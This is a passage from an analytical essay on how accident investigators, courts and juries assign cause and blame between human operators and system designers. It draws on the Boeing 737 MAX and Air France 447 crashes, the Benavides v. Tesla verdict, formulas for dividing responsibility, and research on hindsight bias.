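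The pilots on the aircraft's previous flight had faced the same fault. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches and landed safely. They did not write in the log that the stick shaker had run continuously or that they had used the runaway-stabiliser checklist, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew. On the accident flight, the captain countered MCAS with his trim switches about twenty times and then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed too little to counteract it.

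The committee listed nine contributing factors and no probable cause. Its definition of a contributing factor, which World of Aviation reproduced, is close to ICAO's. It explained that the factors were in chronological order, which did not indicate how much each had contributed. In brief, they were:

1. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, which followed industry guidelines but were wrong
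2. Boeing's acceptance of a single sensor on the strength of those assumptions
3. The vulnerability of MCAS to a false reading from that sensor
4. The lack of guidance about MCAS in manuals and training
5. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors, which Boeing had not enabled correctly
6. The miscalibrated sensor
7. An installation check that failed to reveal the miscalibration
8. The incomplete log entry
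9. The crew's difficulty in managing the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio traffic

The first item separates cause from fault. Boeing had followed accepted guidance about pilots' responses, but the committee still counted Boeing's assumptions as a factor because real crews behaved differently. In the last item, the committee similarly attributed the pilots' difficulty partly to the situation and partly to weaknesses in flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in training.

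### Ethiopian 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing and the FAA had already told airlines that a failed sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements, and had directed pilots to the cut-out switches. Investigators therefore had to consider why this crew still lost control despite having access to information that the Lion Air crew lacked.

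The left sensor failed moments after take-off and the stick shaker started. The captain engaged the autopilot on his third attempt, but it disconnected 33 seconds later. As the flaps finished retracting, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where a lower number means further nose-down. The captain pulled back hard but used the electric trim for only two seconds. MCAS activated again and moved the stabiliser to 0.4. The captain then trimmed for nine seconds, bringing it back to 2.3. During that time, the first officer suggested the cut-out switches and the captain agreed.

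The cut-out switches stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was still out of trim and accelerating. The first officer tried to trim manually and reported that it was not working. About two and a half minutes after the crew had used the switches, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), states that the recorder registers such inputs only when both switches are in their normal position. The crew had therefore turned the power back on. MCAS activated again five seconds after the last input, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

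The NTSB and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took part in the Ethiopian investigation, and each published objections to its report. The table draws on their comments and on *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary from the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary.

| | EAIB | NTSB | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | Repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, due to false sensor data | MCAS, together with the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and management of thrust | MCAS, with the crew's actions and poor coordination also playing a role |
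| Contributing factors | Ten, concerning MCAS and Boeing's analysis, alerts, training and communication | The airline's failure to prepare its crews; an object striking the sensor | Five additions, concerning missed procedures, the autopilot, trim, thrust and how the airline briefed pilots |
| Origin of the false reading | An electrical or production fault | Impact by a foreign object | Impact by a foreign object, most likely a bird |

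None of the three disputed the role of MCAS. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* quotes a BEA statement agreeing with the Ethiopian analysis on that point.

The EAIB called the MCAS activation "unrecoverable", while the NTSB argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have regained control. The flight data support the NTSB's view for the first minute or so of the emergency. Electric trim worked when the captain used it, and his nine-second input fully offset the second MCAS activation. If he had kept trimming until the column needed no force, and only then cut power to the electric trim, the aircraft would have been much easier to fly. The BEA added that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim as much as they needed.

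The simulator evidence is weaker than it looks, because pilots tested after two well-known crashes are not surprised by MCAS. The EAIB was also right that later in the flight, after the crew had cut power to the electric trim, turning the wheel by hand would have taken too much force and time. Cutting that power was the main step in Boeing's bulletin.

According to the BEA, the stick shaker and the mismatched airspeeds in the first minute each called for a procedure that included disengaging the autopilot and the autothrottle. The captain did neither and tried three times to engage the autopilot. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, which steadily increased the control forces.

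The Ethiopian investigators noted that the training manual recommended using automation to reduce workload in abnormal situations. They also pointed to Boeing's bulletin, whose wording suggested that the sensor problem could arise only in manual flight. A pilot who had read it might reasonably have thought that engaging the autopilot would avoid the problem. The autothrottle should have reduced thrust after take-off, but the false sensor data prevented this.

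The airspeed alert is harder to assign because it belongs in an account of both the crew's performance and the aircraft's design. The flight recorder did not capture it, but investigators inferred from calculations and simulator work that it appeared on both pilots' screens. Neither pilot mentioned it, so the BEA concluded that they had most probably not seen it. This explains why they missed the checklist, but it also supports the EAIB's finding that Boeing had never evaluated how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' recognition of a fault.

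The BEA's main complaint was that the EAIB had not explained the pilots' behaviour through their training, their experience and the airline's organisation. The first officer had only 361 hours of flying experience. The BEA thought he was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and regretted that the EAIB had removed parts of the cockpit transcript that illustrated his difficulties. In his favour, the published transcript shows that he was the one who proposed the cut-out switches, 40 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

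The BEA also criticised the airline for distributing the new MCAS guidance only through Logipad, an electronic document system, which gave the airline no way to check that pilots had understood the guidance. The EAIB blamed Boeing for not answering safety questions from the airline, and its lead investigator, quoted by Africanews (2022), accused the company of failing to "disclose early and attentively". These criticisms are compatible, and the EAIB itself recommended that Ethiopian Airlines develop procedures for following up its questions to manufacturers.

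Investigators disagreed about what broke the sensor. The BEA relied on wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis of how the part could break. The sensor's manufacturer had concluded from this work that only an impact could have produced the recorded data, by snapping off the vane and tearing its heater wires. The BEA and the NTSB both accepted this conclusion, although the manufacturer had a reason to prefer a bird strike to a production defect as the explanation. The EAIB blamed "production quality defects", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, and also cited electrical problems in the aircraft.

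An anti-ice caution came on seconds after the sensor failed, which is consistent with either torn heater wires or an electrical fault. SKYbrary's summary of the EAIB report mentions no significant or recurring defect in the aircraft's technical log, which makes a long-standing electrical problem less likely. The impact theory therefore has better support. It does little to reduce Boeing's responsibility, because birds often strike aircraft near airports, and a design that depends on one exposed sensor has to allow for that.

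The reviewers had little chance to test the electrical theory before publication. ICAO's rules let participating states comment on a draft and have their comments appended if the investigators do not adopt them. Flightradar24 reported that the EAIB instead linked to outdated versions of both sets of comments. In January 2023, the NTSB said that the EAIB had made substantive changes after the review and that the evidence did not support its finding of electrical problems.

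Each body had ties that might have influenced its view. The EAIB answers to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and state-owned Ethiopian Airlines was one of its technical advisers. The NTSB represented the country that designed and built the aircraft, and Boeing and the FAA joined its team for work on the flight recorder. More emphasis on the crew would ease pressure on Boeing and the FAA. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, although the French company Safran also co-produces the 737 MAX's engines.

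These interests do not predict the positions very well. If the BEA had wanted to help Airbus, it would have had reason to welcome a report that blamed only Boeing, yet it asked for more about the pilots. In September 2019 the NTSB had sent the FAA seven recommendations criticising how manufacturers tested their assumptions about pilots, and the EAIB had endorsed all seven in its interim report. The ties are a reason to check each body's evidence, which is mostly physical on trim and the sensor.

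### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330's flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

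The BEA's final report of July 2012 describes the accident as a succession of six events. The first is the loss of reliable airspeed readings. The other five concern the crew: they made inappropriate control inputs, did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, recognized late that the aircraft was leaving its flight path, did not identify the approaching stall, and did not diagnose the stall once it had begun.

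A second list gives factors that could explain those events. The crew had no high-altitude training in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Nothing in the cockpit clearly showed that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's inputs, at times showed nose-up commands, which may have persuaded the crew that their actions were right.

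The stall warning relied on angle-of-attack readings, which the aircraft's computers rejected as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The aircraft was falling so steeply that its measured speed dropped below that limit, so the warning stopped in the middle of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the measured speed rose and the warning returned, but pulling the nose up again could silence it.

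This logic may help to explain why the crew did not recover, but not why the aircraft stalled. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped, and neither pilot had mentioned it. The BEA suggested several reasons, including little exposure to the warning in training and brief earlier warnings that the pilots could have taken for false alarms. It also questioned the assumption that a crew will keep control after a sudden failure and quickly diagnose it. Boeing made much the same assumption about MCAS.

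The BEA also faced suspicion because it was a French body examining a French airline and an Airbus aircraft. In 2011, the French airline pilots' union, the SNPL, suspended its participation after learning that the BEA had removed a draft recommendation about the stall warning from an interim report. The BEA said it needed to finish studying human factors first, and in its final report it asked regulators to review how the warning worked. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the SNPL welcomed the later conviction of Airbus and Air France.

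French courts changed direction more than once before convicting Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023, the trial court acquitted both companies, finding that they had been imprudent but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

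In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Cour d'appel de Paris set out four faults by Airbus:

- It had not provided a cockpit message explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had classified the loss of airspeed as "major" instead of "hazardous", and the higher category would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft.
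- It had been slow to inform airlines about the earlier incidents.

The court faulted Air France for inadequate training and for failing to learn from its crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009. For every fault, it found in nearly the same words that the negligence had contributed in an "indirect but certain" way to the situation that made the deaths possible. Under French law, a court can convict a company of manslaughter for ordinary negligence that led to a death only indirectly, but the causal link must be certain.

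The two courts therefore disagreed about whether this crew would have flown the aircraft properly if Airbus and Air France had acted differently. The appeal court was sure that the cockpit message would have enabled them to. That is hard to be certain of, given that the same pilots did not react to a stall warning for 54 seconds. But a message at the start might have worked by telling them what was wrong before they became confused. The argument is stronger for the faults taken together, since pilots who had practised the procedure would have been more likely to understand the message and act on it.

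Airbus argued that the pilots' errors broke the chain of causation and were the sole cause of the accident. The court said the case file did not support this argument, which it could reject without finding that the pilots had flown well. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus said the ruling contradicted the acquittal and the earlier dismissal, and announced an appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Air France also said it would appeal.

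### How the format of a finding affects who seems to be at fault

The Indonesian committee declined to rank its nine factors, but readers ranked them anyway. The Los Angeles Times put design and pilot failures in its headline, while DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) named only the design. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, wrote that the committee had found Boeing to be the "catalyst". Even an unranked list can emphasize some factors over others. Five of the nine items concern Boeing, partly because the committee split the single-sensor problem into two. The list's chronological order also puts the manufacturer first and the crew last.

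Investigators who write a probable cause must decide which factors to state most prominently. In the Ethiopian case, the NTSB would have kept MCAS in the probable cause and added the crew. The dispute went beyond ranking, because the EAIB had also left the crew out of its contributing factors. With the Indonesian format, the EAIB could have included the pilots without ranking them above or below Boeing. Readers could then have seen that a faulty design started the emergency and that better use of trim might have ended it.

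Anyone who reads only the first of the BEA's two lists on flight 447 will focus mainly on the pilots. The training and cockpit displays that help to explain the pilots' actions appear in the second list.

A criminal verdict can cover only the accused, so the verdict on flight 447 could not cover the pilots, who were dead. The appeal court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), although it had described each of their faults as an indirect contribution. The two descriptions are consistent if "responsible" means criminally guilty, but a newspaper reader could easily conclude that the pilots' actions had played no part. The BEA's report includes the missing airspeed message among its explanations for the pilots' errors, and the court listed it first among Airbus's faults.

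## Can cause be divided into percentages?

The French criminal courts could only convict or acquit Airbus and Air France, but a civil jury can assign each party a percentage of responsibility. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. These percentages determined how much of the victims' compensation Tesla had to pay. We can learn little from them about what caused the crash, because the same facts are compatible with many other divisions.

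### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in the dark along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with no central divider. Autopilot was on and had capped the cruising speed at 45 mph, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

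The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) gives the undisputed facts. McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

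Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers' attention better and made the car brake for what it had detected. They also criticised the name "Autopilot", which many people have long considered misleading, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

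Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that only one car sold in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, used maps to restrict where its system worked, and that the CT6 was a different, hands-free product. It added that such limits would be of little use to a system that steers by lane markings. But Tesla's software had lowered the speed cap because Card Sound Road was not a highway, so the company could tell what kind of road the car was on, as it could at Williston.

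The plaintiffs' best evidence concerned McGee's inattention. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times after he ignored repeated warnings. These shutoffs are called "strikeouts". After each one, he would pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot on again, usually within a few minutes. He had already done this once on the trip that ended in the crash. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash.

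Tesla objected that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that night. Judge Beth Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury. She reasoned that longer lockouts would either have made McGee more careful or, if he hadn't changed his behavior, have made him much more likely to be locked out that night. This answers Tesla's objection well, but it doesn't show that a lockout would have prevented the crash. Moore conceded that McGee might have reached for the phone and crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in cars without it.

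The evidence about the name was weaker. McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving but had expected it to stop for a parked car. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, had no study showing that the name confused drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

Tesla maintained that McGee was the "sole cause". His hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, his foot was overriding the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. This shows that McGee was a cause, but to show that he was the only one, Tesla also had to prove that a better design would have made no difference. Its case on braking was strong, since emergency braking in 2019 was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane and the plaintiffs never named a car that would have stopped.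 Its case on lockouts was weaker, and Tesla has since introduced a one-week suspension.

### From percentages to dollars

The jury valued the loss of Benavides Leon at $59 million and Angulo's injuries at $70 million, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* by the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed 33% of that $129 million, or $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of $242.57 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

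Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that evidence about missing crash data, Elon Musk's statements and other accidents had prejudiced the jury. She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

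One dispute in the appeal depends on the 33%. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the cap should apply to Tesla's share, which would allow $127.71 million. On that reading, the $200 million would stand only if the jury had put Tesla's share at about 52% or more. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to apply the cap to Tesla's share if it does not throw out the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

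The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that promotes free enterprise, goes further and argues that a manufacturer should pay no punitive damages if someone else was mainly at fault. A percentage is a poor basis for that rule because shares of fault are relative. A company that behaved very badly can still have the smaller share if the driver behaved worse.

### Why the facts do not fix the shares

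Suppose the crash needed both McGee's distraction and Tesla's decision to allow Autopilot on that road, so that removing either one would have prevented all the harm. By the counterfactual test, each factor accounts for 100% of the harm, and the two shares add up to 200%. An investigator can scale them down to 50% each because we expect shares to total 100%, but nothing about the crash makes either factor less important.

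The same problem arises with risks across many crashes. Epidemiologists measure the effect of a factor by its attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have happened without it:

$$AF = \frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_1}$$

Here *R*₁ is the risk with the factor present and *R*₀ is the risk without it. In 1,000 hypothetical crashes, drivers were distracted and the product had a design gap, such as weak attention checks.

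| What would have prevented the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Removing the distraction, but not closing the design gap | 400 |
| Closing the design gap, but not removing the distraction | 100 |
| Either change by itself | 400 |
| Neither change, nor both together | 100 |

Removing the distraction would prevent 800 of the 1,000 crashes, so its attributable fraction is 80%. Closing the design gap would prevent 500, or 50%. A tenth of the crashes would have happened even with both changes, yet the fractions add up to 130% because 400 crashes count towards both.

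Each figure is correct and useful on its own. An agency that could fix only the design would want to know that it could prevent half the crashes. But it is a mistake to treat the figures as shares of one total or to apply them to a single crash. The distraction was necessary in 800 of these crashes and made no difference in the other 200, so it was not 80% of the cause of any of them.

An equal split avoids totals above 100%, but each party's share depends on how the investigator lists the factors. Suppose an account of Key Largo names three necessary factors: McGee's speed, his reaching for the phone and the lack of a road restriction. The designer gets one third of the cause. If another investigator treats speed as a background condition and lists the phone, the lack of a road restriction and the weak attention checks, the designer gets two thirds for the same crash. Counting the items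 on the Indonesian committee's list for Lion Air 610 has the same problem.

### Two formulas for dividing responsibility

Mathematicians have proposed more principled rules. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who worked on game theory, published a method for dividing what a group achieves among its members. It imagines the members joining one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order:

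$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of members, *R* runs over all the orders in which they could join, and *P* is the set of members who join before member *i*. The function *v* gives the value that any set of members achieves together. The result, *φ*, is member *i*'s Shapley value.

For the 1,000 crashes, the "members" are the two changes and the value is the number of crashes prevented. Removing the distraction first prevents 800 crashes, and closing the design gap then prevents another 100. Closing the design gap first prevents 500, and removing the distraction then prevents another 400. Averaging the two orders attributes 600 crashes to distraction and 300 to design. The rule gives each change half of the 400 crashes that either one alone would have prevented, so the shares now add up to the 900 crashes that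 the two changes prevent together.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole, members who contribute equally must get equal shares, a member who never adds anything must get nothing, and the shares for two combined problems must equal the sum of the shares for each. These conditions are attractive for dividing a profit, but applying the rule to an accident requires a figure for every combination of factors, which means 1,024 figures for ten factors. Investigators rarely have more than a few. The rule also gives equal weight to every order in which the factors could be added, so it doesn't account for who acted first, who knew of the danger or whose job it was to prevent it.

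The Shapley value also leaves open what to count as a member. If the members are three necessary factors, each gets one third, so a designer who controls two of them gets two thirds and a driver who controls the other gets one third. If the members are the people and organisations instead, the driver and the designer are equally indispensable and get half each.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern took a different approach in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They asked how far a situation is from one in which the outcome would depend on the factor in question:

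$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

*k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor became decisive. A factor that is not a cause under any such change gets zero.

In the invented case of the pallet truck with a dead battery in its stop button, better software alone would have saved the colleague's foot, so *k* is 0 and the software's degree of responsibility is 1. A louder alert and a fresh battery would have helped only together, so *k* is 1 for both the faint alert and the dead battery, and each gets 1/2.

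These numbers add up to 2 and are not meant to be shares. If the distraction and the design were both necessary at Key Largo, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The measure assigns some responsibility to failed safeguards, which testing one factor at a time can miss. For comparison, the Shapley values of the same three factors are 2/3 for the software and 1/6 each for the alert and the battery.

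Chockler and Halpern's formula requires an agreed causal model, including which variables belong in it. It also gives every change equal weight, so replacing a battery counts as much as redesigning a machine's vision. The formula does not include what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern defined a separate "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person thought possible before acting.

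### What a jury compares

As Hanson Bridgett describes the verdict form, the Miami jury found separately that the defect and McGee's negligence were each a legal cause of the harm, and neither finding reduced the other. The jurors did not divide causation. They gave percentages, without using a formula, in answer to a further question about how to divide responsibility between the two.

Lawyers call this exercise comparative fault. In the California lawsuit over the Mountain View crash, Trellis' *Special Verdict Form* has jurors assign a "percentage of fault" to each party, including Tesla and the state highway agency. The percentages add up to 100% because the form requires it, whatever the facts of the crash.

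To see the difference between fault and causation, suppose McGee had fainted instead of reaching for his phone. The car would have taken the same path to the Tahoe, still with no road restriction and no alert. A jury would probably have assigned him little or no fault and Tesla a larger share, although Tesla had done nothing different. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, does list causal strength among the considerations for assigning percentages, alongside the nature of each person's conduct and their awareness of the risk, but it gives no rule for combining them.

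The Washington Legal Foundation points out that the plaintiffs in *Benavides* tried the case only on strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. The jurors therefore had to weigh a driver's negligence against a product's defect, which are especially hard to compare because they have no common unit. To award punitive damages, the jurors separately had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla.

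The shares also depend on which parties can be assigned one. The jury divided all the responsibility between McGee and Tesla, leaving none for whoever designed the unlit junction, where other drivers had also run the stop sign. If the jury had assigned 10% to a road authority, McGee's share, Tesla's share or both would have had to be smaller.

### Why courts need percentages and safety reports do not

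A court has to divide the damages even if the facts don't determine each party's share. Without percentages, it would have to make one party pay everything or let a small fault by the claimant cancel the claim. It is reasonable to leave the division to jurors who have heard weeks of evidence about both parties' conduct, and appeal courts can review their decision.

Even so, small differences in the percentages can greatly change how much a victim's family recovers. The victims at Key Largo were bystanders, so McGee's 67% did not count against them. In most Autopilot deaths the victim is the driver, and Marquette University Law School notes that in most states a driver with that share of the fault would recover nothing from Tesla. A family can receive half its losses if the jury assigns the driver 49% of the fault, and nothing if it assigns 51%.

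Percentages also affect how much designers have reason to spend on prevention. Suppose a better lockout would prevent one crash like this, and the designer expects to pay 33% of the $129 million in compensation. The designer then has a financial reason to spend up to $42.57 million on the lockout. If the lockout would cost $60 million, the designer would save money by leaving it out, even though the harm prevented is worth more than twice that. The designer's share of fault can therefore be a poor guide to how much prevention is worthwhile. Punitive damages can make up the difference or far exceed it.

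The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears the second result. It calls such liability an "innovation tax" and argues that Tesla could have reduced its exposure by offering no driver assistance at all. It also warns that jurors judge old products by newer standards. Hindsight is a danger in a trial held six years after the crash, and Florida law requires juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made. But a manufacturer worried about this verdict has cheaper options than abandoning driver assistance, such as locking out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, as Tesla now does.

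Safety boards don't divide compensation, so they lack the main reason for accepting such a rough number. A figure of 33% in an accident report would also look like a finding about blame, which is outside a safety board's job, and manufacturers and pilots' unions would have strong reason to dispute it during the investigation. The NTSB does rank causes above contributing factors, which involves some of the same judgement, but it doesn't claim to know how much more one contributed than the other.

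A percentage could also mislead people acting on the report. Readers might take "33% design" to mean that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes, when it might prevent all of them or hardly any. A designer with a small share might conclude that the remedy was mostly someone else's job. A board can give more useful numbers by estimating how much each change would reduce the risk. It should give a range for each estimate and warn readers not to add the estimates together. In the example of the 1,000 crashes, it would report that removing distraction would reduce the risk by 80% and closing the design gap would reduce it by 50%. If nobody knows how to stop drivers from picking up their phones, closing the design gap is the change to pursue.

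## Do investigators blame the user too readily?

Many safety researchers believe that investigators stop looking once they have found fault with the person at the controls. If they are right, investigations understate the designer's part before anyone tries to quantify it. Counts of published findings only partly support this belief. In most kinds of transport, the NTSB names organisations at least as often as individuals, but in road accidents it tends to put human error in the probable cause and design among the contributing factors. The evidence is stronger for the errors of judgement that could lead to unfair blame, although most of it comes from experiments on people who are not investigators.

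### Counts of causes in accident reports

Richard Holden's *People or Systems?* (2009) reviewed NTSB findings on 27 major aviation accidents. Pilots or flight crew were the main cause in 26 of them (96%), according to the summary in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*.

Michael Holloway of NASA and Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow got a very different result from a larger sample. *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* covers all 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. Each man separately broke the Board's statements of cause into single items and sorted them into categories. Where the table gives a range, the two disagreed.

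| | Aviation (30 reports) | Highway (21 reports) | All transport (114 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports citing an individual | 70–73% | 76% | 59–67% |
| Reports citing an organisation | 63% | 76–81% | 77–83% |
| Reports citing equipment or design | 33–37% | 48–62% | 41–46% |
| Reports citing an individual but no organisation | 9 | 0 | 15–16 |

So the NTSB did not usually stop at the operator. Aviation came closest to the critics' description, but even there about three in ten reports cited no individual. Every main cause is also a cause, so Holden's 96%, which counts main causes, should be the lower figure if the samples were alike. The gap must come from which accidents he chose or how he read the findings.

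In these counts, "organisation" means the operating company and the regulator, and Holloway and Johnson put design under equipment, so the organisation figures don't show how cause divides between user and designer. Their detailed results for highway accidents are more useful because they count design separately. Human error made up 43% to 45% of the items in the probable causes, and design only 2% to 8%. Among the contributing factors, design was more common than human error, at 27% to 33% compared with 17% to 22%.

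That looks like a habit of ranking the driver above the design, as the NTSB did at Williston and in the two Ford crashes. But some of the design factors explain the injuries rather than the crash. In one accident, a bus driver fell asleep, and the design factor was the lack of restraints for his passengers. It would be odd to rank that above the driver falling asleep as a cause of the crash.

Johnson and Holloway also studied 27 Canadian aviation reports in *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*. One of them attributed over half of the probable causes to human error, and the other attributed 75%. Company management accounted for about 1% of probable causes but more than a quarter of contributing factors. However, Canada's Transportation Safety Board doesn't separate causes from contributing factors, so the two men had to do it themselves. One found 53 causes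 and 35 contributing factors, while the other found 44 and 71. The ranking that put pilots first therefore came from two expert readers rather than the Board, much as newspapers ranked the Indonesian committee's unranked list.

Differences between countries may also reflect the kinds of accident more than the investigators. Johnson and Holloway compared their aviation results in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*, and individual error made up 37% of all the items in the US reports and 50% in the Canadian ones. The Canadian sample included many more private pilots in small aircraft. On such flights one person handles most of the tasks, and there is less technology and less of an organisation to fault.

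In an informal tally of more recent reports, *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, the consultancy Aerossurance scored 17 NTSB air accident reports issued between 2016 and 2021 and attributed 8.5 of the probable causes to the crew. It took off a full point for one report that praised a crew, so 9.5 would be a fairer score. The NTSB has since attributed the January 2025 midair collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, largely to systemic breakdowns. According to Starling Insights, it criticized the FAA most sharply.

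None of these counts can show that investigators blame users *too* readily. That would require knowing how often users really were the main cause, and the only large record of that is the investigators' own findings.

### How people judge a crash afterwards

Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those he had told that the British won put it at about 57%. In a second experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

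Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. Researchers have reproduced it many times, although the average effect is modest. An investigator looking at the Williston crash knows that a truck appeared in the last ten seconds. For the driver, those seconds began like the 37 minutes before them, when Autopilot had been on and nothing had gone wrong.

Hindsight bias makes whoever is under examination look more at fault, and most inquiries examine the user first. It affects how designers are judged too. After two crashes, Boeing's decision to rely on one sensor looks more obviously reckless than it may have looked to its engineers.

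Other research tests whether people treat humans and machines differently. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and their co-authors (2020) asked participants to judge invented crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. In the important cases, the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake.

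| Study | Participants analysed | Material | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 recruited online | Short scenario | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 recruited online | Short scenario | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 recruited online | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

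*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the first study, when the machine drove and the human supervised, participants rated the human at about 73 out of 100 on average and the machine at 57. When a second machine supervised instead, the driving machine's rating rose to 68.

It may be reasonable to expect more of a human supervisor than of a machine, but it is harder to defend blaming the machine less because its supervisor was human, since the machine had made the same mistake. When only one driver erred, by swerving into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver heavily, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

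The effect nearly disappeared in the best sample, and a gap of 2.6 points on a scale of 100 is too small to distort many verdicts. Awad and colleagues expected jurors to be too lenient with carmakers, but the Miami jury in *Benavides* punished Tesla heavily even though it held the driver mainly responsible.

In a later study, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado compared human drivers with fully automated cars that made the same mistakes, and found that people blamed the automated cars more. So people do not always favour machines. They blame the machine less when a human is there to share the blame, as when someone supervises a Level 2 car or an AI agent. All of these participants were members of the public reading short descriptions, and a professional investigator with months of evidence may do better.

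### Why an inquiry stops at the user

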